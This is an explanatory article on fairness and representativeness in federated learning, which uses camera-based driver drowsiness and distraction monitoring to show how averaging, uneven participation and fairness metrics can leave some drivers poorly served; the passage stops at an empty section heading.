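# Fairness and representativeness of federated models across different clients, with driver monitoring as the example

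## What federated learning and driver monitoring are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that collected them. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server, which merges the copies. A client might be a phone, a hospital or a car. Clients usually differ in their users and equipment, and some hold far more data than others or are seldom online. A shared model can therefore work well on average but badly for particular people or machines. Driver monitoring systems use a camera in the car to detect whether the driver is drowsy or distracted. They are a useful example because a driver for whom the model works badly may get no warning before a crash.

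### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, meaning the single shared model.
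2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, often going over the data several times.
3. Each client returns its adjusted model. The data stay behind.
4. The server averages the returned models number by number, weighting each by the amount of data its client holds. The result is the global model for the next round.

The procedure tries to minimise a weighted sum of the clients' losses, where loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse:

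$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model and $K$ for the number of clients. Client $k$ has a set $\mathcal{P}_k$ of $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the number of examples on all clients together. Each example $i$ consists of an input $x_i$, such as a picture of a face, and a label $y_i$, such as "yawning", and $\ell$ is the loss on that one example. $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, and $f(w)$ is the average loss over all examples, rather than over clients or people. If a federation had two cars, one with 9,000 images and the other with 1,000, the first car's average loss would get nine tenths of the weight in $f(w)$, which is one reason averaging favours some clients. When only some clients take part in a round, the server has to rescale their weights to add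 up to one.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks, each on a different set of 600 images of handwritten digits. When the networks started from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same weights, as clients do in every round of FedAvg, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. However, both sets were random samples from one collection, which is not true of the data in two people's cars.

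Federations come in two broad sizes. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, allows for both by defining the sources of data as "devices or entities". McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, with a great many clients that each hold few examples and join only when charging and on wi-fi. Other federations consist of a few institutions with large stores of data and permanent connections. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes one that the chipmaker runs with two clients, where the server takes updates from one client at a time instead of averaging them. In a federation of phones or cars, the worry is that an unusual device will hardly ever take part. When the only clients are two companies, both take part every time, and the unusual people are somewhere within their data.

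### From camera to warning

Cars have separate warnings for driver drowsiness and distraction. EU law has required drowsiness warnings in new vehicles since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026, according to ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, a November 2026 account of an audit by a European research project. The drowsiness rule does not require a camera, and many cars infer tiredness from steering. Distraction is harder to judge from steering, and Shu (2026) reported in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that the new requirement makes in-cabin cameras and sensors critical equipment in one of the world's largest car markets.

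*FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for detecting yawns, with the typical stages. Cameras on the dashboard and at the rear-view mirror film the cabin. A face detector finds the driver's face in each frame and crops out passengers, seats and scenery. A neural network then labels the cropped face "yawn" or "no yawn". The last module tracks these labels over time and triggers a "Stop/Slow" alert once the number of yawning frames exceeds twice the frame rate, or about two seconds' worth.

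Other systems differ in the third stage. Some measure how much of the time the eyelids cover the eyes, or track head position and gaze. Others look at posture and hands. The model in *SecureDrive-FL* (2026) sorts images of drivers into ten classes, including texting, drinking and reaching behind. The EU rule on distraction is based on gaze. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who looks at the low part of the cabin, such as the lap or the footwell, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

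### Missed drivers and false alarms

A monitoring system can fail to warn a drowsy driver (a miss, or false negative), or it can warn an alert one (a false alarm, or false positive). A miss can lead to a crash, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the tests for drowsiness warnings, attributes 10 to 25% of road crashes in the Union to fatigue. Manufacturers test with at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. They then compute each person's sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which the system gave a warning. A system passes if average sensitivity exceeds 40%, so it can pass even if it misses more than half of the episodes. It can also pass if the manufacturer shows statistically that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. The Commission prefers the second criterion because it protects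 each driver and not only the average one, but it lets the manufacturer choose. The acceptance criteria contain no numerical limit on false alarms.

False alarms do harm more slowly, by teaching drivers to ignore the system or switch it off. For What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), testers drove six new cars round a ten-mile loop. After a single yawn, one car told its driver they were too tired to drive. Another gave three distraction warnings in one lap although the driver was concentrating, and a third gave repeated warnings until the driver raised the seat enough for the camera to see their eyes. The magazine reported that many owners turn such systems off, but gave no figure. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 American Subaru owners. Only 4% had switched the system off in their settings,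 mostly because of annoyance and too many alerts, and 70% would want it again. This is reassuring, but it covers only one well-liked system, and Cox and colleagues point out that the drivers who receive many alerts are probably those who would benefit most from them.

A lower threshold misses fewer drowsy drivers but sets off more false alarms, which annoy alert drivers. Because people yawn, blink and sit differently, a single threshold can miss drowsiness in one driver and cause false alarms for another.

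### Why researchers want to train in the car, and whether anyone does

Mujtaba and colleagues write that developers still train driver-monitoring models off-site on fixed datasets, and that such models adapt poorly to real driving. Better data exist in customers' cars, but they are videos of people's faces. Lindskog, Spannagl and Prehofer (2024) make the usual case for a federated approach in *Federated Learning for Drowsiness Detection in Connected Vehicles*. They argue that sending the video to one place is impractical because of its size and privacy concerns, while a single car collects too little data to train a good model alone. Both EU rules allow a warning system to keep continuously only the data it needs to function, within a "closed-loop system". This hinders the creation of a central video archive, and may also hinder storing face images in the car for later training, which federated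 learning needs.

Driver monitoring also lacks a ready source of labels. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning best suited to tasks where ordinary use produces the labels, as when a person types the word that a keyboard had to predict. Drivers don't record when they become drowsy. Prototypes tend to avoid this problem by using recordings that people have already labelled, which a fleet of customers' cars would not have.

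No carmaker appears to have publicly documented training a driver-monitoring model by federated learning in its customers' cars. Companies need not publish what they do, so this is weak evidence that none does. What has appeared in public falls short of it in one of two ways:

- **Real use on another task.** NVIDIA's platform had been in production for over a year at the time of its account and had yielded a dozen models, but these look outwards, at traffic signs, other vehicles and obstacles. The clients are training systems holding data from different countries, not cars on the road. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, from a Swedish research institute working with the software company Zenseact, also concerns the road and is research.
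- **Driver monitoring as a prototype.** Lindskog and colleagues worked partly at the car-parts supplier DENSO, and Prehofer lists driver monitoring among federated uses in slides for the company. Their published experiment, however, ran on one desktop graphics card with simulated clients. Mujtaba and colleagues went further on the hardware side and trained yawn classifiers on small computers of the sort a car could carry, with up to 115 clients in the federation, but the data came from public recordings.

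The industry consortium AECC (2024) has also described how the process would run in vehicles. Its proof of concept follows the steps of federated averaging, then has each vehicle train the model a little more to fit its driver's habits.

### What counts as a client

That last step assumes that a vehicle has one driver. Many have several, and in driver monitoring a client could be a person, a car, a taxi firm's fleet or a whole manufacturer. The choice determines whose results a developer sees. Suppose two people share a car, and one accounts for 90% of the drowsy episodes. The model catches 95% of this person's episodes but only half of the other's. The car's overall figure is 90.5%, which looks fine. If the car then adapts the model to its own data, the model adapts mostly to the person it already serves well. Similarly, if the clients are manufacturers, two brands can have equal averages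 while the model performs badly for thousands of drivers in each.

Treating each driver as a client would avoid this, but the car would then have to identify who is driving. The EU distraction rule forbids the warning system from using camera images to identify the driver, so the car would need another signal, such as a personal key or a profile the driver selects.

Researchers have mostly chosen what a client represents by convenience. Each client in *SecureDrive-FL* holds images of three to five drivers, which resembles a family car. Lindskog and colleagues assigned individual video frames to clients at random, so their clients don't correspond to drivers or cars. In *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing*, a review of 211 studies, Li, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) call such artificial divisions a "simplified setup" and give the example of an activity dataset from 12 people split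 among four invented clients. A random split removes most of the differences between clients, which a study of fairness would need to observe.

### How client data differ

If all the examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss $F_k$ would on average equal the overall loss $f$. Such data is called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Real clients hold non-IID data, whose distribution differs from client to client, so $F_k$ can be a very poor approximation of $f$. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the differences between vehicles' data to drivers' behaviour, sensors and surroundings. The table lists the forms these differences take, along with differences in the amount of data. $P_k$ is the probability distribution of client $k$'s data, and the cases are illustrative.

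| What differs | In symbols | A driver-monitoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies | $P_k(y)$ | A night-shift nurse's car records far more yawns than a car for the school run. |
| Appearance of inputs | $P_k(x)$ | One camera sits on the steering column and looks up at the face; another looks across from the windscreen pillar. |
| Relation of input to label | $P_k(y \mid x)$ | Half-closed eyelids mean drowsiness in one driver and are another driver's normal look. |
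| Amount | $n_k$ | A taxi films its driver ten hours a day, a pensioner's car one hour a week. |
| Change over time | $P_k$ moves between rounds | A driver grows a beard, or wears sunglasses from May to September. |

The third row is the hardest for a single model to handle. If the same picture should count as "drowsy" for one person and "alert" for another, a model that sees only the picture cannot be right for both, whereas more data or a larger network can help it cope with several camera angles. Different labelling habits can create the same conflict even when the drivers do not differ. Lindskog and colleagues found that videos marked "Yawning" in YawDD, a public set of recordings of 107 drivers, also contained stretches of normal driving, and they relabelled the whole set frame by frame. If one client kept the old labels and another used the new ones, they would give opposite labels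 to some of the same frames.

### Client fairness, group fairness and representativeness

Unequal results in a federation can mean a lack of client fairness, group fairness or representativeness. Client fairness is how evenly the model's performance, or its benefit, is spread across clients. Group fairness is how evenly the model treats groups of people, such as women and men, whose members may be spread across many clients. Representativeness is how closely the clients and data that shape the model match the population that will use it.

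In ALFIE's audit, one drowsiness model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men. If a hundred cars used that model, and each was shared by one woman and one man who were drowsy equally often, every car would have a miss rate of 23%. Client fairness would be perfect, but women would still go without a warning about twice as often as men. If the model instead worked equally well for women and men, but twenty cars had a poor camera and missed half of all episodes, client fairness would be bad. Group fairness would be intact as long as both sexes drove those twenty cars equally often. And if all hundred cars were new, expensive and from one country, the federation would represent that country's wealthier drivers, even if the model worked equally well for all of them.

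The EU distraction rule shows how much a test can differ from the population of drivers. The authorities' spot check needs only one test driver, by default without glasses, headwear or facial hair, although the manufacturer may allow them. The manufacturer must separately document tests with human drivers showing that the system works for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union".

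## How averaging and uneven participation favour some clients

Federated averaging can serve a minority of cars badly even when every car follows the procedure and nothing breaks down. A toy fleet is enough to show this. It has 100 cars, 90 with camera A and ten with camera B, and they train a model with a single adjustable number, $w$. Cars with camera A have loss $w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. Cars with camera B have loss $(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$. With equal weight for every car, training minimises

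$$f(w)=0.9\,w^2+0.1\,(w-1)^2$$

The slope of this curve, $1.8w+0.2(w-1)$, is zero at $w=0.1$, where the loss is 0.01 for camera A and 0.81 for camera B. This value of $w$ minimises the average loss, so the training has worked as intended.

In this fleet, $w$ always equals camera B's share of the total influence on the model. If the B cars connect half as often, they count for five cars in a typical round instead of ten, so $w$ falls to 5/95, or about 0.053. Their loss rises to about 0.90, while the A cars' loss falls from 0.01 to 0.003. The increase for each B car is about twelve times the decrease for each A car.

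### Data, training steps and attendance

A client gains influence by holding more data, taking more training steps in each round, or taking part in more rounds. FedAvg deliberately gives more weight to clients with more data, but the effect of steps is less obvious. A step is one small adjustment of the model, calculated from a small batch of examples. Each step moves a car's copy a little closer to the value that suits that car, so a car that takes more steps returns a copy that has moved further. In *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that, for losses shaped like those of the toy fleet, if clients have equal weight and take small steps, FedAvg settles on the average of their best values, weighted by how many steps each client takes. If A cars took twice as many steps as B cars, $w$ would again be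 0.053.

Clients with more data also take more training steps. In the method of McMahan and colleagues, each client goes over its data a fixed number of times in batches of equal size, so a client with twice the data takes twice the steps. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that large clients therefore gain influence twice, through their weight in the average and through their extra steps. If the steps are small, influence grows with the square of the amount of data. In the earlier example of two cars with 9,000 and 1,000 images, the car with more images would have about 99% of the influence instead of 90%. The effect fades if the cars train for so long in each round that every copy of the model reaches its own best value, because further steps then change nothing.

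*Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) gives the matching result for attendance: under FedAvg, a client's weight is proportional to the probability that it is available. One experiment in *FedeRage* (2026) had three clients that took part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. By that rule the two rare clients, 40% of the federation, had 10% of the influence, and FedAvg fitted them worse. Taken together, and for small steps, the three effects roughly multiply:

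$$\text{influence of client }k\;\approx\;\frac{n_k\,\tau_k\,q_k}{\sum_j n_j\,\tau_j\,q_j}$$

Here $n_k$ is the amount of data client $k$ has, $\tau_k$ is the number of steps it takes per round, and $q_k$ is the probability that it takes part. If all three were half as large for B cars as for A cars, each B car would have one eighth the weight of an A car. Then $w$ would be 0.014 and camera B's loss would be 0.97.

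Participation also varies over time. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives the example of clients in different time zones, which come online in turn. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) covers clients whose participation in one round affects their chance of taking part in the next. Such patterns can harm the model even if all clients are equally available in the long run. In a simulation in the first paper, 100 clients shared one probability of taking part, which rose and fell in a cycle. Accuracy fell by more than 10% when the swings grew. However, under the formula used, larger swings also lowered average participation from 9% to 5% of clients per round, so part of the fall may reflect fewer participants.

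### Client drift and three corrections

Local training causes problems even when all cars take the same number of steps. During a round, each car's copy of the model moves towards the value that suits its own data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift and proves that it slows FedAvg even if all clients take part in every round and use all their data at every step. The average of the drifted copies moves towards the average of the clients' own best values, which may differ from the value with the lowest average loss.

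In the toy fleet, the value with the lowest average loss equals the average of the cars' own best values, because both loss curves are equally steep. Suppose instead that camera B's loss is $4(w-1)^2$. The average loss is then lowest at $w\approx0.31$. But if every car trains until it reaches its own best value, 90 cars return 0, 10 return 1, and the server's average is 0.1. This drift raises camera B's loss from about 1.9 to 3.2.

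FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, holds the copies together with a penalty. Each client minimises

$$F_k(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w^t\rVert^2$$

where $w^t$ is the global model at the start of the round and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which servers running FedAvg commonly discard. In the tests with the greatest differences between clients, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. The penalty also dampens the advantage of taking more steps. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a client that takes 40 steps has four times the influence of one that takes ten. If $\mu$ times the step size is 0.1, this falls to about one and a half times. A stronger penalty reduces it further but makes training slower.

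SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step. A client keeps an estimate $c_k$ of the direction in which its own data pull the model, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. Each local step is then

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\bigl(g_k(w)-c_k+c\bigr)$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the client's loss on one batch and $\eta$ the step size. The correction removes the client's usual pull and puts the fleet's in its place, so a B car trains roughly as if it held everyone's data. With an ideal correction, as *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) puts it, all clients converge to the same optimum. The price is about twice the communication, and each car has to store its estimate between rounds. A car that is seldom online would be working with an old one.

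FedNova, from Wang and colleagues, adjusts for clients taking unequal numbers of training steps. The server divides each client's total change to the model by the number of steps that client took, then takes the weighted average. In an image recognition test, 16 clients took between 16 and 408 steps per round. FedNova reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for FedAvg and 60.4% for FedProx. All clients shared one test set, so it is unclear which of them gained.

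### Why better convergence is not fairness

The three corrections bring training closer to the average loss it was meant to minimise. They can also help a minority. In the steeper example, correcting for drift lowers camera B's loss from 3.2 to 1.9, though that is still twenty times camera A's. In the original fleet, FedNova would cancel the advantage of A cars that took extra steps and bring $w$ back to 0.1, where camera B's loss is 0.81. If every car took only one step per round, there would be no drift, and training would still end at $w = 0.1$.

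A proof of convergence shows that training settles, and often how fast, but the weights given to clients determine where it settles. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of simple (convex) losses, FedAvg converges even if clients take part with unequal probabilities that the server doesn't know. However, the problem it solves then depends on those probabilities. Faster training can also reduce accuracy for the intended population. The 2024 paper on unavailability mentions a scheme that speeds up convergence by picking clients unevenly but leaves a permanent error. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) treats stability and fairness separately, combining a correction for drift with a different objective to protect badly served clients.

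### How a car gets into a round, or doesn't

Before its update can be weighted, a car has to join a round and finish training. Consider a cheap car with camera B that its owner parks on the street. If training is optional, the owner has to consent, and people who dislike having a camera in the cabin will probably refuse more often. The car also needs a connection, and on the street it has to rely on the mobile network, whereas a car in a private garage may be within reach of the home wi-fi. Poor coverage can cut it off, as can frequent switching between base stations at high speed. Training also needs power. An electric car can train while it charges, but a parked petrol car would drain its battery.

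A car that passes all of these tests can report to the server. *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes what usually happens next. The server waits briefly for devices to check in (20 seconds in the paper's experiments), then selects some of them at random and sets a deadline. Random selection gives an equal chance only to the cars that have passed the tests and checked in on time. If a selected car misses the deadline because its processor or connection is slow, the server ignores its work. If too few devices report in time, the server abandons the round and discards the work of the punctual devices too.

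Small disadvantages compound over such a sequence. If B cars pass each of six tests (consent, connection, power, computing capacity, deadline and selection) 90% as often as A cars, they complete rounds only 53% as often. None of the six differences would look alarming by itself, but together they come close to the case in which B cars connect half as often and their loss rises to 0.90.

The cars that drop out may also hold unusual data. Li and colleagues warn that discarding slow devices biases the sample if those devices hold particular kinds of data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different times. In driver monitoring, night-shift workers may be the worst case. If a server trains overnight, when most cars are parked, it will miss the cars whose drivers are on the road then and most likely to be drowsy.

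### How much unequal devices and habits cost

Abdelmoniem and colleagues measured these effects in about 5,000 simulated training runs with some 1,500 configurations. They used five tasks: recognising handwriting, detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities, predicting text from Reddit and from Shakespeare, and classifying synthetic data. The simulator took device availability from records of a real app in three countries. It had three classes of device speed and 20 patterns of network speed. For each task the researchers compared four situations:

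- Devices are identical and always available.
- Devices differ but are always available.
- Devices are identical but come and go with their users' habits.
- Devices differ and also come and go.

They repeated each configuration five times with different random choices. They measured fairness with Jain's index, $(\sum_i x_i)^2/(N\sum_i x_i^2)$, where $x_i$ is client $i$'s accuracy and $N$ is the number of clients. The index equals 1 if all clients have the same nonzero accuracy and $1/N$ if only one client has nonzero accuracy.

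When clients differed in both devices and habits, half of the experiments had an average accuracy below 88% of the baseline, and some never produced a working model. Among the runs that did, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 4.6 and Jain's index by a factor of up to 2.2. Average accuracy was mostly reduced more by differences between devices, and fairness by differences in habits. This distinction matters for cars because a carmaker can fit a faster processor but has little control over when people drive and park.

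The server's settings changed the results a good deal. Longer deadlines helped slow devices up to a point, after which they only wasted time. Extra passes over the local data made many devices miss the deadline, and the model failed to converge in nearly all the situations where clients differed. When devices differed, selecting more clients per round lowered both accuracy and fairness, partly because more of the selected devices failed to finish. Requiring a high share of devices to report on time led to abandoned rounds, while requiring a low share let a few fast devices shape the model.

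Neither FedProx nor q-FFL, an objective that gives more weight to clients with high losses, improved accuracy or fairness in these experiments, and FedProx sometimes made the model fail. Li and colleagues had found large gains for FedProx, and Abdelmoniem and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different test conditions. They suspect that changes to the algorithm do little here because the damage comes mostly from how the system runs. That is plausible, since changing the loss function cannot recover updates that never arrive. None of the five tasks involved drivers, and the devices were modelled on phones, so the size of the effect in cars is unknown.

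### Fairness for clients that come and go

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, argue that one should judge fairness over the whole of training and not round by round. Each time a client takes part, they record how much its loss falls. They add up these gains and divide the total by the client's availability $\pi_k$, the fraction of rounds in which it is online:

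$$\tilde u_k(T)=\frac{1}{\pi_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_k(t)\,\Delta F_k(t)$$

$A_k(t)$ is 1 if client $k$ takes part in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta F_k(t)$ is the fall in that client's loss. Cumulative utility parity means that $\tilde u_k$ is similar for all clients, so each gets a comparable benefit per opportunity to take part.

To do this, the server chooses among the clients online with probability proportional to $1/\pi_k$ and gives extra priority to those that have missed many rounds. It also estimates what an absent client would have contributed from that client's last model, and gives this estimate less weight as it ages. Behfar and Mortier tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with 100 clients that each held only two kinds. They based availability on records of real phones, more than a fifth of which were ready to train less than 5% of the time.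 The table shows the results after 50 rounds. PHP-FL is an earlier method that reweights clients by their estimated chance of taking part. The spread of benefit is the standard deviation of $\tilde u_k$ divided by its mean. The inequality of selection is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the server selects all clients equally often.

| Method | Average accuracy | Jain's index of accuracy | Spread of benefit | Inequality of selection |
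|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-FFL | 60.1% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| PHP-FL | 67.7% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| New method, no estimates for absent clients | 80.4% | 0.975 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| New method, with estimates | 80.4% | 0.975 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The gains in accuracy and in equality of selection are large, but they come from one image task. The fall from 0.28 to 0.19 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the estimates change only the record of benefits. They do not affect training, so accuracy is identical in the last two rows and no client would notice a difference. Jain's index can also stay high when some clients have much lower accuracy than others. If 90 clients had 90% accuracy and ten had 50%, it would still be 0.98.

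Choosing clients in proportion to $1/\pi_k$ gives them all the same number of turns in the long run, but the proof that the method narrows the spread of benefit assumes that turns are proportional to availability, which is roughly what random choice among the clients online would give. These are consistent only if all clients are equally available, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

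This definition of parity is questionable for driver monitoring. If one car is online half the time and another a tenth of the time, parity holds when the first gains five times as much in total as the second. That is a reasonable way to judge a server, which can't select an offline car, but a poor way to judge a safety system, because the second driver needs the warning just as much.

### Rare clients and absent ones

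Reweighting can correct under-representation as long as the under-represented clients sometimes take part. If B cars connect half as often as A cars, the server can double the weight of their updates, and $w$ returns from 0.053 to 0.1. FedAWE, the method in the 2024 paper on unavailability, does this without data on how often each car connects. It multiplies a returning client's update by the number of rounds since it last took part. A car that has missed four rounds counts five times when it comes back, so every car has about the same total weight over the course of training.

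The repair only restores the weights the server intended, and at $w=0.1$ camera B's loss is still 0.81. Large weights on rare updates also make training erratic, because one unusual week of driving can then have a large effect on the model. Priority in selection cannot make a car take part more often than it is online, so a car that is online in one round out of twenty cannot take part in one out of ten.

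If no B car ever takes part, $w$ falls to 0 and camera B's loss rises to 1. Weighting by $1/q_k$ cannot correct this, because $q_k$ is zero and the server has no update to multiply. FedAWE's guarantee excludes this case by requiring every client to have some minimum chance of taking part in each round, and Behfar and Mortier exclude it by requiring every availability to be above zero. FedAWE still helped in tests where the chance was occasionally zero, but those clients come back. The problem is smaller when only some B cars are absent. If five of the ten B cars refuse consent, the server can double the weight of the other five, which works provided that the drivers who refuse resemble those who agree.

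Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, measured how much worse a model does on clients that never took part in training. They held out some clients entirely, along with part of each remaining client's data. The participation gap is the difference in performance between the held-out clients and the held-out data of the participating clients. They found this gap in all six tasks, four with images and two with text. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that most studies still test only on new data from participating clients. For driver monitoring, this would mean testing on new recordings of the drivers whose data trained the model.

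The way researchers divide data among simulated clients can hide the gap. When Yuan and colleagues divided handwritten digits by writer, the gap was clear. It nearly vanished when they ignored who had written the digits and gave each client a different mix of them, even though these mixes differed more than those of real writers. Similarly, a driver-monitoring prototype that gives each simulated car a different share of yawns, but spreads images of each driver across many cars, will probably appear to work better on new drivers than it actually does.

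Even a careful test of this kind assumes that the clients set aside come from the same population as those that trained. It can estimate how well the model will work for the next driver with camera A, or with camera B if some B cars took part. It can't estimate this for a camera, region or group of drivers missing from both the training and test clients. The server's records don't show the omission either, since they cover only the cars that connect. To find it, a manufacturer would have to compare those records with its sales records. To test the model on the missing cars, it would then have to get recordings another way, such as from paid volunteers.

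## How fairness across clients is measured

To measure client fairness, researchers usually test the global model on each client's own data and condense the results into one number. The choice of summary number can change which model looks best. Suppose a carmaker is choosing between three models for five drivers. The table shows each model's accuracy for each driver, in percent. The last row is for standalone models, each trained only on data from that driver's car.

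| | Drivers 1–4 (each) | Driver 5 | Average | Variance | Worst driver | Smallest gain over standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 70 | +2 |
| Model B | 84 | 79 | 83 | 4 | 79 | −6 |
| Model C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Standalone models | 90 | 68 | 85.6 | 77 | 68 | – |

Model A has the highest average, and model B has the best result for the worst-served driver. Model C has the lowest variance, but no driver does better with C than with A.

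### Averages, spread and the worst-served clients

If $a_k$ is the model's accuracy for client $k$ and there are $K$ clients, the average and the variance are

$$\bar a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

The average doesn't show how accuracy varies across drivers. Model A's average would be the same if all five drivers had 90%. The average can hide even more of this variation if the carmaker weights drivers by how much data they have, as FedAvg does in training. If driver 5 supplied only 2% of the test clips, model A's weighted average would be 94.5%.

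Variance is the usual measure of client fairness. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) call one model fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across devices, and they mainly use variance to measure this. Variance ignores how good the results are, so C gets a perfect score. It also ignores whether the one driver who differs has higher or lower accuracy than the others. The variance would still be 100 if four drivers had 65% and one had 90%. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues avoid models like C by seeking more uniform results at about the same average accuracy. They do not aim for identical accuracy, because devices' data differ too much.

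Variance also has no fixed scale, so it is hard to compare between tasks. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Jain's index, on which model A scores 0.99 out of 1. The paper suggests 0.8 as the threshold for acceptable fairness, but applies it to an average of four measures. On Jain's index of accuracy alone, a model that was always right for 80% of clients and always wrong for the rest would score 0.8.

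Worst-client accuracy, $\min_k a_k$, depends on a single client, which in a large fleet may be a car with a dirty lens or wrongly labelled clips. Worst-decile accuracy is steadier because it averages over the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy, but it can hide poor accuracy in a smaller group. If 1% of cars had an accuracy of 30% and the next-worst 9% had 90%, the worst decile would average 84%.

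### Loss parity, loss gaps and gains over training alone

Some drivers are harder to monitor than others, whichever model the car uses. Erraji and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of parity. Both use the client's loss $F_k(w)$, and both allow a small variance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{loss parity:}\quad \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl(F_k(w)\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{loss gap parity:}\quad \operatorname{Var}_k\bigl(F_k(w)-F_k^*\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

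Here $F_k^*$ is the lowest loss that a model of the same type can reach on client $k$'s data, so $F_k(w)-F_k^*$ is the client's extra loss from using the shared model.

Loss parity ignores differences in difficulty between clients. If it holds exactly, every client's loss is at least the largest $F_k^*$ in the federation, because the client with that minimum cannot go below it and all the others must have the same loss. For example, if one driver wears dark glasses and no model can get that driver's loss below 0.6, then every driver's loss must be at least 0.6.

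Loss gap parity avoids this but ignores how well the model works in absolute terms. If a cheap camera makes a driver's face nearly unreadable at night, even the best model trained on that driver's data will be bad, and an equally bad global model will have a gap of zero. The gap is also hard to measure because nobody knows $F_k^*$. Erraji and colleagues estimate it by training the best model they can on part of a client's data and testing it on the rest. A client with few examples will get a poor model, so the estimate of $F_k^*$ will be too high and the gap will look too small.

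When researchers measure gaps on held-back data, a gap can be negative, which means that the client gained from federated learning. The gain over a standalone model is the same comparison in terms of accuracy:

$$g_k=a_k-s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the standalone model's accuracy. For the five drivers, the variance of the gains is 1.4 for model A, 46 for B and 77 for C. This is the reverse of the order by variance of accuracy. Model A gives every driver a small gain, while B gives driver 5 eleven points and leaves the other four six points worse off than if they had trained alone. If they knew this, those four would have good reason to leave the federation.

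### Levelling down

A carmaker that judged fairness only by variance would replace model A with model C. Four drivers would lose 25 points each and driver 5 would gain nothing. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making better-served groups worse off to reduce a disparity, without helping anyone else. They trace it to the habit of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, which shrinks whether the worse-served group improves or the better-served group declines. They consider possible justifications, including levelling down as a means to social change, but conclude that these rarely hold in practice. It is hard to think of a justification in driver monitoring, because making the system work worse for one driver does not make another driver safer.

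Model B is harder to judge because driver 5 gains nine points compared with model A, while the other four drivers lose eleven each. B levels down if they lost more than was necessary for driver 5's gain. If training could have produced a model with 90% for them and 79% for driver 5, they lost six of those eleven points unnecessarily. And if the carmaker can install model A in those four drivers' cars and model B in driver 5's, driver 5 keeps the gain and the others lose nothing.

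Equalising loss gaps can level down too. If a fourth model had an accuracy of 80% for drivers 1 to 4 and 58% for driver 5, every driver would be ten points worse off than with a standalone model, and the gains would have no variance. Erraji and colleagues saw this happen with EAGLE, their training method that penalises uneven loss gaps. They tested it on images of handwritten digits with five clients, each of which had a different share of ambiguous digits. With a weak penalty, all five clients did better than they would have alone, and the variance of the gaps was 0.086. With a penalty ten times as strong, the variance fell to 0.005, but all five did worse than they would have alone, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%.

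### Group fairness inside each client and overall

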